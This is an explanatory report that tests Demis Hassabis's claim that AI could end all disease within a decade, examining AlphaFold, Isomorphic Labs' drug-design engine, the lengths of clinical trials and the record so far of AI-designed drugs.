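# Demis Hassabis's claim that AI could end all disease within a decade

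## What Hassabis said and what would make it true

Demis Hassabis is a British computer scientist who was a chess prodigy and a video game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, a London laboratory that set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do everything the human mind can. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He also leads Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Google's parent, Alphabet, spun out of the AlphaFold work. In April 2025, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, he told the American news programme 60 Minutes that AI might end disease within about ten years. Many outlets repeated the remark, often more firmly than he had made it.

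### The exchange on 60 Minutes

Hassabis made the claim in *What's next for AI at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence lab* (2025), a 60 Minutes segment that CBS broadcast on 20 April. He was telling the correspondent, Scott Pelley, what AlphaFold might do for medicine. He said that it takes, on average, "10 years and billions of dollars to design just one drug", and that AI could perhaps cut that "from years to maybe months or maybe even weeks". He granted that this sounded incredible, but said people had once thought the same about working out protein structures quickly. He then added that "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI". Asked whether that could mean the end of disease, he replied, "I think that's within reach," and added, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not."

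The wording of Hassabis's remarks is fairly well supported. CBS News' own written summary of the broadcast, *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, quotes his sentence about drug design in full but only paraphrases his answer about disease. The best source for that answer is Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025), published two days after the broadcast. Fanatical Futurist (2025), a weaker source, has identical wording. VentureBeat (2025) reported the "one day maybe" sentence the day after the broadcast.

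Counting the drug sentence, Hassabis said "maybe" five times in this short stretch. Press reports dropped most of this hedging. The Business Today headline turned "the next decade or so" into "just 10 years". Bizz Buzz's *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Could Eradicate All Diseases within a Decade* (2025) put a reworded version of the drug sentence in quotation marks and added "if we worked hard", which is not in the CBS version. AIM Research's *DeepMind Says AI Is the Microscope of the Future* quotes him as saying there is "a good chance we could cure many diseases", which matches none of the other accounts. That version is safer to ignore, since it is more confident than what he said and covers only many diseases, when he had accepted all.

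### From protein to medicine

Hassabis made two claims in that exchange, one about how fast people can design drugs and one about whether disease will end.

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids. Each chain folds into a particular shape, which gives strong clues to the protein's function. Proteins do most of the body's work, from contracting muscles to carrying signals between neurons, and a protein that folds wrongly or is overactive can cause illness. A drug's *target* is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that it is meant to act on. Statins, for example, block an enzyme that the liver uses to make cholesterol. A *drug candidate* is a molecule that developers have chosen to test as a possible medicine but that no regulator has yet approved.

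Drug development starts with a target protein and some reason to think that acting on it will help with a particular disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that binds firmly to the target, leaves other proteins alone and lasts long enough in the body to work. The best molecule becomes the candidate for preclinical testing in the laboratory and in animals. Researchers then test it in people, checking safety and dose in Phase 1, looking for first signs of benefit in Phase 2, and seeking proof in large groups of patients in Phase 3. A regulator then reviews the results. In a Davos interview transcribed in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said that going from target to market takes ten years on average and that roughly one drug in ten succeeds.

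That figure shows a mistake in the television version. The "10 years" covers all of drug development, including human trials, while the "weeks" can apply only to the search for a molecule. Comparing the two makes the time saved look much greater than it would be. Hassabis knows the difference. In the same Fortune interview, he said that new drugs would still have to go through human trials and that he wants to move almost all of the search and design onto computers.

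Even if AI speeds up drug design as much as Hassabis claims, the end of disease could still be a long way off. Faster design yields more candidates, but trials must still show that each one is safe and effective in patients. And where nobody understands what causes a disease, there may be no target to design a drug against.

### Radical abundance and the AGI assumption

Hassabis's claim about disease on 60 Minutes was part of a larger forecast. He also predicted AGI within five to ten years and "radical abundance", which CBS News explains as the elimination of scarcity. He explained the phrase that same spring in a TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). If AI helps to develop nuclear fusion, better batteries and superconductors, he argued, energy would cost almost nothing. It would then be cheap to desalinate seawater, which would deal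 with water shortages, and to make rocket fuel, which would open the way to mining asteroids. One person could then have more resources without leaving less for someone else.

Perrigo objected that land would still be finite and that somebody would still own the asteroids. Hassabis agreed that politics would have to deal with who holds power, and said he had not spent much time on redistribution. The objection matters for medicine too, because even if cures were abundant, people would still have to decide who gets them.

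Hassabis was counting on AGI, which did not exist, to drive all this. When TIME asked him about the best case if someone builds AGI, he expressed the hope of "potentially curing maybe all diseases with AI" and gave the timing as "10-plus years from now". He began his remarks to Wired, which Fortune (2025) reported that June, with the condition "If everything goes well". He had also said on 60 Minutes that the AI of the day could not yet come up with a truly new hypothesis.

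His dates for AGI and for the end of disease are hard to reconcile. If AGI came in 2030, the early end of his range, it would have about five years to end disease before the decade was up, and if it came at the late end, it would have no time left. The claim about faster drug design doesn't have this problem, because AlphaFold and the Isomorphic systems are specialised tools that can be built without AGI.

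### How the wording changed

Hassabis has returned to the subject often, and his hopes for the speed of drug discovery have been fairly steady. In September 2025, Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025) reported that he wanted to see it drop to months "in the next couple of years", perhaps even faster. In a talk at Stanford the following May, which McDowell (2026) published in June, he again hoped to go from years to months, "maybe even one day, weeks".

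Hassabis gave a more striking number in the Davos interview of early 2026, saying that searching for drug molecules on a computer is "hundreds, thousands of times more efficient" than searching in a wet lab, where chemists make and test real compounds. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the magazine's news story, reported that the *process* of drug discovery could become "1,000 times more efficient". That wording extends his claim from one step to the whole process, and a reader could easily think it included clinical trials.

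Hassabis has since become less definite about when disease will end. Asked at Davos for his boldest prediction, he said that "done right", there would be "a new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, between 2036 and 2041, and added, "That's what I hope". He thought medicine would look nothing like it does today and treatments would fit the individual patient, but he did not say that disease would be over.

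In May 2026, closing the keynote at Google's annual developer conference, I/O, Hassabis spoke of rethinking drug discovery "with the goal of one day solving all disease", but gave no date. *'Solve all diseases,' you say?* (Song, 2026), a column for The Verge, puts that day at least 20 years away, and probably more. Song is a reporter who covers health technology, and her estimate rests on no calculation, but she was surely right that an ordinary listener would hear a much bigger claim than the researchers in the hall did. A few hours after the keynote, Hassabis himself described a smaller goal. Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, quotes him saying that Isomorphic wants a technology that cures "hundreds of diseases".

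Other people kept repeating the ten-year timeline. In *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything*, a video interview from the day after the keynote, Nickson (2026) told Hassabis, "you think curing all disease in ten years is possible," and asked whether the commercial success of AI was getting in the way. Hassabis answered the question about commerce without repeating or correcting the timeline. The video's description leaves out any "maybe" and says he believes AI "will help cure every disease on Earth within a decade".

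In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He continued to lead Isomorphic and planned to be more active there. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains the messages that he and Pichai sent to staff. Hassabis wrote that AI should now prove its worth and "help finally cure diseases like cancer". This is closer to a work programme than a forecast, and again it has no deadline.

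The date has softened, though Hassabis does not retract it in any of these statements. He may have just returned to where he started, since "one day maybe" was his own phrase on 60 Minutes and he gave the decade only when the interviewer pressed him further. Meanwhile, his forecast for AGI became firmer. In April 2025 he gave a range of five to ten years, and by the Stanford talk he was saying 2030, plus or minus a year. If ending disease depended only on AGI, the two dates should have moved together. Perhaps he now allows more time for everything that comes after the computing, but he has not said so.

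### Three readings of the claim

If a decade means exactly ten years, the year to check Hassabis's claim is 2035. The evidence to look for then depends on how one interprets his claim.

**(a) Drug candidates are designed in weeks.** To confirm this, companies would have to go routinely from a chosen target to a molecule fit for preclinical testing within a few weeks, on many kinds of target. One fast example would not be enough, because some targets are easy. The dates on which companies open programmes and name their candidates would provide most of the evidence. The quickly designed candidates would also have to do at least as well in later tests as the slower ones. Otherwise, failures in the clinic would offset the time saved in design.

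**(b) An effective treatment exists for every known disease.** A judge could check this by going through a standard catalogue, such as the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, and looking for an approved treatment that works against each illness. This would be tedious but simple in principle, once the judge had decided what counts as working. Modern HIV drugs, for example, suppress the virus for decades without removing it. Most patients would call that effective, but it isn't a cure. Hassabis said "cure", so a strict judge would count HIV as a failure. There are thousands of known diseases, many of them rare, so reaching the "hundreds" that he named as Isomorphic's aim would be a historic success but still fall well short of treating every disease.

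**(c) People no longer fall ill.** This is the literal meaning of "the end of disease." New cases in cancer registries, infection reports and hospital admissions would have to drop close to zero, and most deaths from illness would also disappear.

The second reading fits his words best. He spoke of curing all disease, and of doing it with better drugs. He told Nickson that in solving diseases "we really just care about the efficacy of the final outcome", which is how people talk about treatments. But his claim was widely repeated as the end of disease, and there are four reasons why having a treatment for every disease would not end disease.

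Ending all disease would require prevention as well as cures. Treatment begins only once somebody is ill, so many people could still fall ill even if every disease had a cure. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, for which doctors never had a good cure. Ageing is a harder problem because the risks of cancer, heart disease and dementia climb steeply with age, and a person who survives one lives on to face the others. To prevent this, medicine would have to slow ageing itself, which is a different project from treating diseases one at a time.

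The list of diseases to cure is never complete, because new infections keep appearing. Covid-19 was unknown in 2018, and bacteria can evolve resistance that makes an old disease untreatable again.

Cures also have to reach patients. Drugs have been able to cure most tuberculosis for decades, yet it still kills more than a million people a year. At Stanford, a student asked Hassabis how the benefits would reach Africa and other poorer regions, where the need is greatest and the infrastructure for research and deployment is weakest. In the answer that McDowell published, he pointed to AlphaFold's free database and to work with a group that develops drugs for neglected diseases. He also hoped that Isomorphic could cut the cost of developing a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less. Profits from medicines for rich countries could then pay for cures that don't need to recover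 their costs. This is a plausible way to get drugs for diseases that companies now ignore, so it helps with (b). It does much less about the weak infrastructure for deployment, since even a very cheap drug requires a clinic to diagnose patients and someone to give it to them.

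## What AlphaFold and Isomorphic Labs can and cannot yet do

Hassabis's hopes for medicine rest largely on one success. Biologists had tried for fifty years to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and in 2020 his team at DeepMind mostly solved the problem with AlphaFold 2. Isomorphic Labs aims to repeat that success on the other hard steps in designing a drug.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

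An average protein could in principle take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, a figure Hassabis gives in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google. Trying them one at a time would take a computer longer than the age of the universe. AlphaFold 2 avoids this search by using clues from evolution and from protein shapes that biologists have already measured.

AlphaFold first searches databases for related proteins, usually from other species. It then lines up their sequences in a table, with one row per protein and one column per position in the chain.

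It then detects columns that change together. Suppose positions 20 and 85 are far apart in the chain but touch when the protein folds. If a mutation puts a larger amino acid at position 20, the protein may keep working only if a smaller one appears at position 85. Many such paired changes accumulate over millions of years of evolution, so two columns that change together are a sign that the two positions touch.

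A neural network uses these hints to predict the protein's shape. Alongside the table, it keeps a grid with an entry for every pair of positions, and it repeatedly uses each to improve the other. The distances between positions have to be consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, for example, A can't be far from C. The last part of the network converts the grid into three-dimensional coordinates for the atoms. The program then runs the result through the network a few more times to refine it.

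AlphaFold 2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. A score above 90 means the predicted position is probably very accurate. A score below 50 often means that this part of the protein has no fixed shape.

The network learned all this from about 150,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates from 1971. Biologists had spent decades measuring these structures, often with X-rays or electron microscopes.

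DeepMind demonstrated the method's accuracy in 2020 at CASP14, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that other scientists have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers considered scores above about 90 comparable to laboratory measurements. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was just under one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best team. By 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had published predictions for about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known, in a free database.

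AlphaFold 2 helped drug developers. In Cancer Research UK's *Has AI solved drug discovery* (2026), a scientist whose lab analysed its models reports that they doubled the number of proteins that look suitable as drug targets. The scientist also warns that such programs are not yet "a magic bullet". AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's static structure, but drug developers need to know what happens when another molecule interacts with it.

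### From shapes to binding

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic released AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It predicts the combined shape of a protein and another molecule, which may be a second protein, a piece of DNA or RNA, or a small molecule such as a drug. The final stage works rather like an AI image generator. It starts with a random cloud of atoms and removes the noise step by step until a structure appears. A chemist can use the result to see how a possible drug might sit in a pocket on its target.

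AlphaFold 3 is weaker on proteins and molecules that are unlike its training examples. This is a serious limitation because drug designers often want to work on such targets and compounds.

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold's successor, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). IsoDDE is a group of models that predict several things a drug designer needs to know, including *binding affinity*, or how tightly a molecule binds to its target. Two molecules can fit the same pocket, but one may bind a thousand times more tightly and so work at a much lower dose. The best older methods estimate affinity by simulating the physics of the atoms, which takes a lot of computing. Isomorphic reports that IsoDDE is more accurate, faster and cheaper than those methods.

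The company's main evidence on structure comes from Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that Škrinjar and colleagues built in 2025 to test predictions of how small molecules sit in proteins. It sorts cases by how closely they resemble the training data. On the least familiar ones, IsoDDE placed the molecule correctly about half the time and AlphaFold 3 about a quarter of the time, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The gap was smaller on familiar cases. Doubling the success rate on the hardest cases is a big step, but IsoDDE still gets about half of them wrong.

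Isomorphic also tested IsoDDE on antibodies, the large proteins used in many modern medicines. IsoDDE made high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, an open model that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The larger ratio is less impressive than it looks, because Boltz-2 would have succeeded in only about 5% of cases even if IsoDDE had succeeded in all of them.

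IsoDDE can also look for places on a protein where a drug might bind. Clinical Laboratory International describes a test on cereblon, the protein that thalidomide acts on. Given only cereblon's amino-acid sequence, IsoDDE found the pocket where thalidomide binds and a second, hidden pocket that scientists had recently discovered. Hidden pockets may let drugs target proteins that seem to have no binding site. But scientists already knew about both of cereblon's pockets, and finding new ones would be stronger evidence.

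Outsiders can check very little of this. They can run Boltz-2 on the public test cases, but they can't run IsoDDE, and Isomorphic's technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), gives results but few details of the method. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who is building open versions of AlphaFold, calls IsoDDE "a major advance" but adds that "we know nothing of the details".

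One of those details is the training data. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried to get private structures from industry, and that nobody outside the company knows how much they helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his team is finding large gains with public data. If he is right, open models should catch up fairly soon. But if private data were essential, some of the "unfamiliar" test cases may have been closer to IsoDDE's training data than they appear. Isomorphic says the cases were very different from its training set, which it has not published.

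### Target D

Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, described the system at work in an essay for the company's fifth anniversary in autumn 2026. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) published a detailed, very enthusiastic account of it. One example concerns a protein that Isomorphic calls only Target D.

A human designer first wrote a specification. It named the target and stated how the drug should change the target's activity and how strictly it should avoid affecting other proteins. It also stated how well the molecule should dissolve and pass into cells. A design agent, an AI program that carries out a long series of steps by itself, then worked on the problem for two to four days.

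About 10⁶⁰ small molecules could in theory be drugs. A drug company's screening library holds between 100,000 and a billion, so even the largest covers almost none of them. The agent can't examine all 10⁶⁰ either, so it generates molecules in batches, predicts how well they meet the specification and uses the results to decide what to try next. On Target D it first tried a wide range of chemical skeletons and later concentrated on the most promising.

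The requirements conflict. A change that makes a molecule more potent may also make it more toxic, and a molecule that dissolves easily may be bad at crossing cell membranes. The agent therefore looked for molecules on the *Pareto frontier*, where no property can improve without making another one worse.

Isomorphic compared the resulting molecules with reference molecules from the scientific literature, which human experts had taken three to five years to develop. It measured how strongly the molecules acted at different concentrations. According to ifeng, the AI's designs did very well and were good starting points for further work.

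This is encouraging but hard to evaluate, because ifeng reports no potency figures and nobody else can repeat the comparison without the target's name. Chemists already had reference molecules that act on Target D, so it was not one of the hard targets that nobody had managed to drug. A good starting point also still has to be developed into a drug candidate, so the two to four days cover only part of the design work that Hassabis hopes to finish in weeks.

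### Money, partners and trial dates

Isomorphic has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds, with $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026. *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the two 2026 rounds were the biggest biotech financings of the year. Thrive Capital led the May round, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the November round, and Alphabet invested in both.

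Drug companies have been more cautious than investors. In 2024 Eli Lilly paid $45 million upfront and Novartis paid $37.5 million, and both will pay much more if the research reaches agreed milestones. Those upfront payments total about 1% of what investors have supplied. But Novartis expanded its deal in 2025 after seeing the work firsthand, which is a more encouraging sign than the original deal. Johnson & Johnson also became a partner in January 2026.

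Merck, the American company known as MSD outside North America, became Isomorphic's fourth large partner on 19 November 2026. Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026) reports that the two companies are looking for a small molecule against a cancer target. Isomorphic supplies designs, while Merck supplies data and will later run the animal studies and human trials itself.

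Isomorphic's own programmes are in cancer and immunology. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced the November funding, it reported "positive preclinical results" that it said were "setting the stage for clinical entry". It did not publish the results, say which candidate would enter trials first or give a date.

Isomorphic had given earlier dates for starting clinical trials. In *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis unveils his vision for Isomorphic*, an interview from about 2023, Dunn asked Hassabis what success would look like in three to five years. Hassabis hoped to have candidates in clinical trials by then, which would mean between 2026 and 2028. The company later set a target of late 2025 and missed it. Agent Scout (2026) reported that by spring 2026 the company was aiming for the end of that year. Jaderberg told an audience in April that it was "gearing up to go into the clinic". On 20 November,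 AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026) still gave the end of 2026 as the goal. By late November, Isomorphic had not announced a first dose in a person.

One-year delays are common in drug development, and Isomorphic is still within the range Hassabis first gave. But it has no results from patients yet, so no one can say whether its designs fail less often than others.

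### Half a dozen more AlphaFolds

Hassabis thinks of knowledge as a tree. He calls some questions "root node problems" because answering them opens up new branches of research, and he counts protein structure among them. On this view, solving a few of these problems could lead to many advances in medicine.

He told Dunn that Isomorphic needed "another half-dozen big breakthroughs", including predicting how proteins interact, how tightly drugs bind, and how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug. The last of these matters because a molecule that binds perfectly to its target is useless if the liver destroys it within minutes. With all the breakthroughs in place, chemists would use the laboratory mainly to confirm what they had found on a computer. He hoped this would cut time and cost by a factor of ten and make candidates more likely to succeed at the next stage.

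Isomorphic has made good progress on this list. AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE predict interactions, and IsoDDE also predicts binding affinity. Isomorphic's progress on predicting what the body does to a drug is harder to judge, because its published comparisons concentrate on binding. Still, the claim that drug *design* can become mostly computational looks reasonable.

It is harder to say whether the same approach can work on disease itself. In his interview with Manyika, Hassabis gives three conditions that make a problem suitable for today's AI methods: a huge space of possible answers, enough data (or a good simulator) to learn how that space is laid out, and a clear objective. Protein folding met all three, with 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, 150,000 solved examples and a physical rule that proteins settle into a low-energy state. Designing a molecule for a known target meets them fairly well, as Target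 D suggests.

Choosing a drug target suits AI much less well. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so the list of possible targets is short. Scientists lack data on what happens in a patient when a drug blocks or activates each target. The objective, a healthier patient, may take years to measure.

### The missing biology

A drug can act on its target as intended and still fail because its designers chose the wrong target. A molecule that binds the same target more tightly would not help. Merck's verubecestat blocked an enzyme that the body needs to make amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The drug cut amyloid in patients' spinal fluid by more than half, but their minds declined just as fast as those of patients on a placebo. Merck abandoned it in 2018.

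David Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, thinks gaps of this kind make up most of the problem. He said in a podcast interview that predicting a protein's structure is "one maybe 1,000th" of the kind of problems in drug discovery, as *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) reported in March. He compared humanity to "a toddler in the language of biology". Lilly uses AlphaFold and is one of Isomorphic's partners, so Ricks has no obvious reason to disparage the technology.

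Ricks and Hassabis agree on more than this suggests. Ricks's sharpest criticism was of chatbots, which learn from human language. He wants "more and more models" of narrow scientific problems, which is roughly what Isomorphic builds. They differ on how many such models medicine needs. Ricks's thousand is a figure of speech, and some problems in drug discovery matter more than others. But if the true number is even in the dozens, half a dozen breakthroughs will leave much of the work undone.

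Data may be a bigger obstacle than the number of models. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, but "there is no Cancer Data Bank," according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*. Much of the necessary data does not exist yet, and some of it can accumulate only as fast as people age. The article also points out that AI does best on problems about single molecules, which are the furthest removed from disease in a whole body.

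Emilia Javorsky takes the argument further in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026). She is a doctor who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. She argues that gaps in data, the complexity of biology, regulation and badly aligned incentives hold cures back, rather than a shortage of intelligence. By some estimates, she writes, medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, yet drug approvals did not rise to match. The five-year survival rate for oesophageal cancer was about 20% when her father had it and 21.9% fourteen years later.

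Javorsky's case is strongest for diseases like that one. Her general claim that all this knowledge has hardly affected cancer deaths goes too far. The age-adjusted American cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke and partly because treatment has improved. The doubling figure is also weak evidence about intelligence, because if researchers are publishing far more than anyone can read, a machine that could read and connect it all might be what they need. She does want more spent on specialised AI tools for jobs such as predicting toxicity and running trials.

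The objection is also much weaker for some diseases. A fault in a single gene causes cystic fibrosis, and a fault in another causes sickle cell disease, so scientists know what to target and better molecular design could help quickly. Most cancers, dementias and psychiatric illnesses have no such simple cause.

### Could AI supply the missing knowledge?

Those who share Hassabis's optimism can reply that the missing data can be collected. The Protein Data Bank also started empty, and several organisations are trying to build something like it for other parts of biology. In TIME's *If AI Can Model Cells, Science Can Deliver Cures* (2026), the head of the research institute Biohub announced a Virtual Biology Initiative to create open data for training models of cells. The Cancer Research Institute has launched an open database on how immune cells respond to cancer treatment over time. The database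 is a small part of what a "Cancer Data Bank" would need, but it records changes in living patients, which a protein structure cannot show.

The larger aim is a *virtual cell*, a computer model accurate enough for scientists to run experiments on it. A large group of researchers set out a plan for one in *How to Build the Virtual Cell with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), partly in the hope of finding the root causes of disease. Such a model could help scientists choose drug targets by predicting what happens when a drug blocks a given protein. Hassabis has wanted to build one for more than twenty years. He would start with a single pathway (a chain of reactions between molecules) and then try a yeast cell. A virtual cell is a long way off, because AlphaFold 3 handles molecules in pairs, while a cell has long chains of interactions among many molecules. Even a perfect model of one cell would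 leave out much of a disease like dementia, which develops over decades and involves many kinds of cell.

Genetics may offer a quicker route, because scientists can learn from mutations that people already carry. Some people are born with a broken copy of a gene called PCSK9. They have unusually low cholesterol and few heart attacks, and that discovery led to a successful class of drugs. Large health databases contain many more such clues, but most of the DNA differences linked to common diseases lie outside genes, where their effects are hard to interpret. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA as input and predicts how changing one of them would affect the activity of nearby genes. Unlike AlphaFold, a tool of this kind is directly relevant to choosing a drug target.

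Scientists may also be able to find drugs without fully understanding the biology behind them. The science blog Nintil argues that we are far from understanding all of biology "but that's okay". Doctors used aspirin for more than seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Researchers can test molecules on diseased cells, keep those that make the cells healthier and look for the mechanism later. AI could speed up this search too, provided the cells in the dish behave enough like those in a patient.

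Isomorphic itself seems to accept that better molecules are not enough. It plans to use part of the November money to work with partners on the mechanisms of disease, and says it already has AI agents that reason about complex biological systems. More general AI might eventually suggest causes that human researchers have missed. Hassabis told Manyika that "asking the right question is the hardest part of science" and that AI could not yet do it. If that changes, biologists should have many more promising targets to test.

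## Whether medicines could be tested in time

Even with the right targets and good molecules, trials in people may take too long to fit into Hassabis's decade.

### Trial lengths and pass rates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Its *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives a typical size, length and pass rate for each phase of clinical trials.

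| Phase | People tested | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

Multiplying the three pass rates shows that a drug entering Phase 1 has a 6% to 7% chance of getting through all three stages. Developers therefore have to put about 15 candidates into trials for each success.

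Other estimates are a little more hopeful. Khairil, Benny and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, put the industry-wide chance of approval at about 8–12%, a range that includes Hassabis's own figure of one in ten. CenterWatch's *Major problems leading to phase 3 failures* gives older figures, in which 62% of single Phase 3 trials succeed. The FDA normally wants two large Phase 3 trials, and if their results were independent, only 38% of drugs would pass both. With CenterWatch's rates for the earlier phases, about 10% of drugs would then get through all three. Cancer drugs have less than a 5% chance of doing so, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

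On the FDA's figures, doubling the Phase 2 pass rate to 66% would cut the number of candidates needed for each success from about 15 to about eight. Preventing every Phase 1 failure would cut it only to 11.

### The latest start for approval by 2035

The FDA's figures for the length of each clinical trial phase add up to about two to seven years. The FDA's review then takes six to ten months, according to Antidote's *From research studies to your pharmacy shelves*. To be approved by the end of 2035, a drug would have to enter trials by early 2028 on the slowest timeline, or by mid-2033 on the fastest.

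Few drugs are that fast, because companies also need time to recruit patients and to plan each phase after seeing the results of the last. Ken Getz, who studies drug development at Tufts University, told CenterWatch that most drugs spend five to seven years in trials. That moves the deadline for a typical drug to between early 2028 and mid-2030. Cancer drugs average 10.8 years, so one that enters trials in January 2027 would typically finish late in 2037.

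Isomorphic had not dosed its first patient by late November 2026. If it starts early in 2027 and takes the usual time, its first drug could win approval between 2032 and 2034. That is within the decade, but it leaves little time for a second attempt. If a drug fails in Phase 3 after five years and researchers learn that they had the wrong target, a drug for the right one would probably come too late.

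### Thousands of diseases, fifty drugs a year

Only about 5% of the roughly 7,000 known rare diseases have an approved treatment. The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024 and 46 in 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. At that rate, it would approve about 430 more by the end of 2035. Even if each new drug treated a different rare disease that now has no approved treatment, covering them all would take nearly 140 years.

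Ending all disease by 2035 would require the FDA to approve about 740 drugs a year. At one success for every 15 candidates, companies would have to put about 100,000 candidates into trials. Some rare diseases have fewer than 300 patients, the number of volunteers in a small Phase 3 trial.

This arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because it is based on a separate drug for every disease and some drugs treat several. Gene editing may go further, because doctors can aim the same basic treatment at different mutations by changing a short stretch of RNA. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby with a rare metabolic disease an editing therapy made for him in about six months. The FDA has since proposed a way to approve such treatments on evidence from a few patients. This looks like a much more promising way to treat thousands of single-gene diseases than running an ordinary trial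 for each. It would do little for most common diseases, which involve many genes.

### How AI-designed drugs have done in people

The FDA has not yet approved any AI-designed drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on 18 November 2026. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly skin patches. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the Japanese company Takeda is developing it.

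In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of psoriasis patients who took zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. Takeda also tested it against Sotyktu, an older pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. Zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in 35% of patients and Sotyktu in 14%, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The FDA is expected to decide on zasocitinib by mid-March 2027.

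It is less clear that zasocitinib counts as AI-designed. Nimbus chose it mainly by simulating the physics of how molecules bind, with some help from machine learning. Extrapolations, a site run by the company that makes the simulation software, reports that the team assessed more than 13,000 compounds this way, which would have taken over five years in a laboratory. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, an interview with Takeda's programme lead, uses the label more readily.

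Zasocitinib is good evidence that better molecules can help patients when the target is already known to be right. In the same interview, Takeda's programme lead said that zasocitinib blocks about 91% of TYK2's activity over a day, while Sotyktu at its usual dose blocks 24%. The drug also illustrates how little of the total time goes on design. The team found the cores of very potent molecules in about three months and identified the final compound in 2020. If approval comes in March 2027, the remaining work will have taken six or seven years.

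Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, fits the label better because AI suggested both the target and the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Rentosertib blocks a protein called TNIK, which researchers had not previously linked to fibrosis.

Insilico tested rentosertib on 71 patients in China in a Phase 2a trial, a small, early kind of Phase 2. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, patients randomly received a placebo, 30 mg of the drug once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. All could keep taking their usual medicines. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fallen by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

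A rise is striking because the disease normally gets steadily worse. But each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer. Insilico began a Phase 3 trial in September 2026, with about 320 patients who will each take the drug or a placebo for a year. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. Recruiting patients and waiting for the last of them to finish will take most of those three years.

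Other AI-designed drugs have failed. DSP-1181, a psychiatric drug from the British company Exscientia, was one of the first to reach human trials. Its developers dropped it after Phase 1 although it seemed safe, as *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* recounts. A drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics found using AI also got no further than Phase 1, according to PharmaVoice. Recursion, one of the best-known companies in the field, had disappointing results with its lead drug, for malformed blood vessels in the brain. In May 2025 it shelved three drugs to save money, as Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reported. Recursion had planned to find 100 drugs good enough for human trials in its first ten years, but Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short* counted four.

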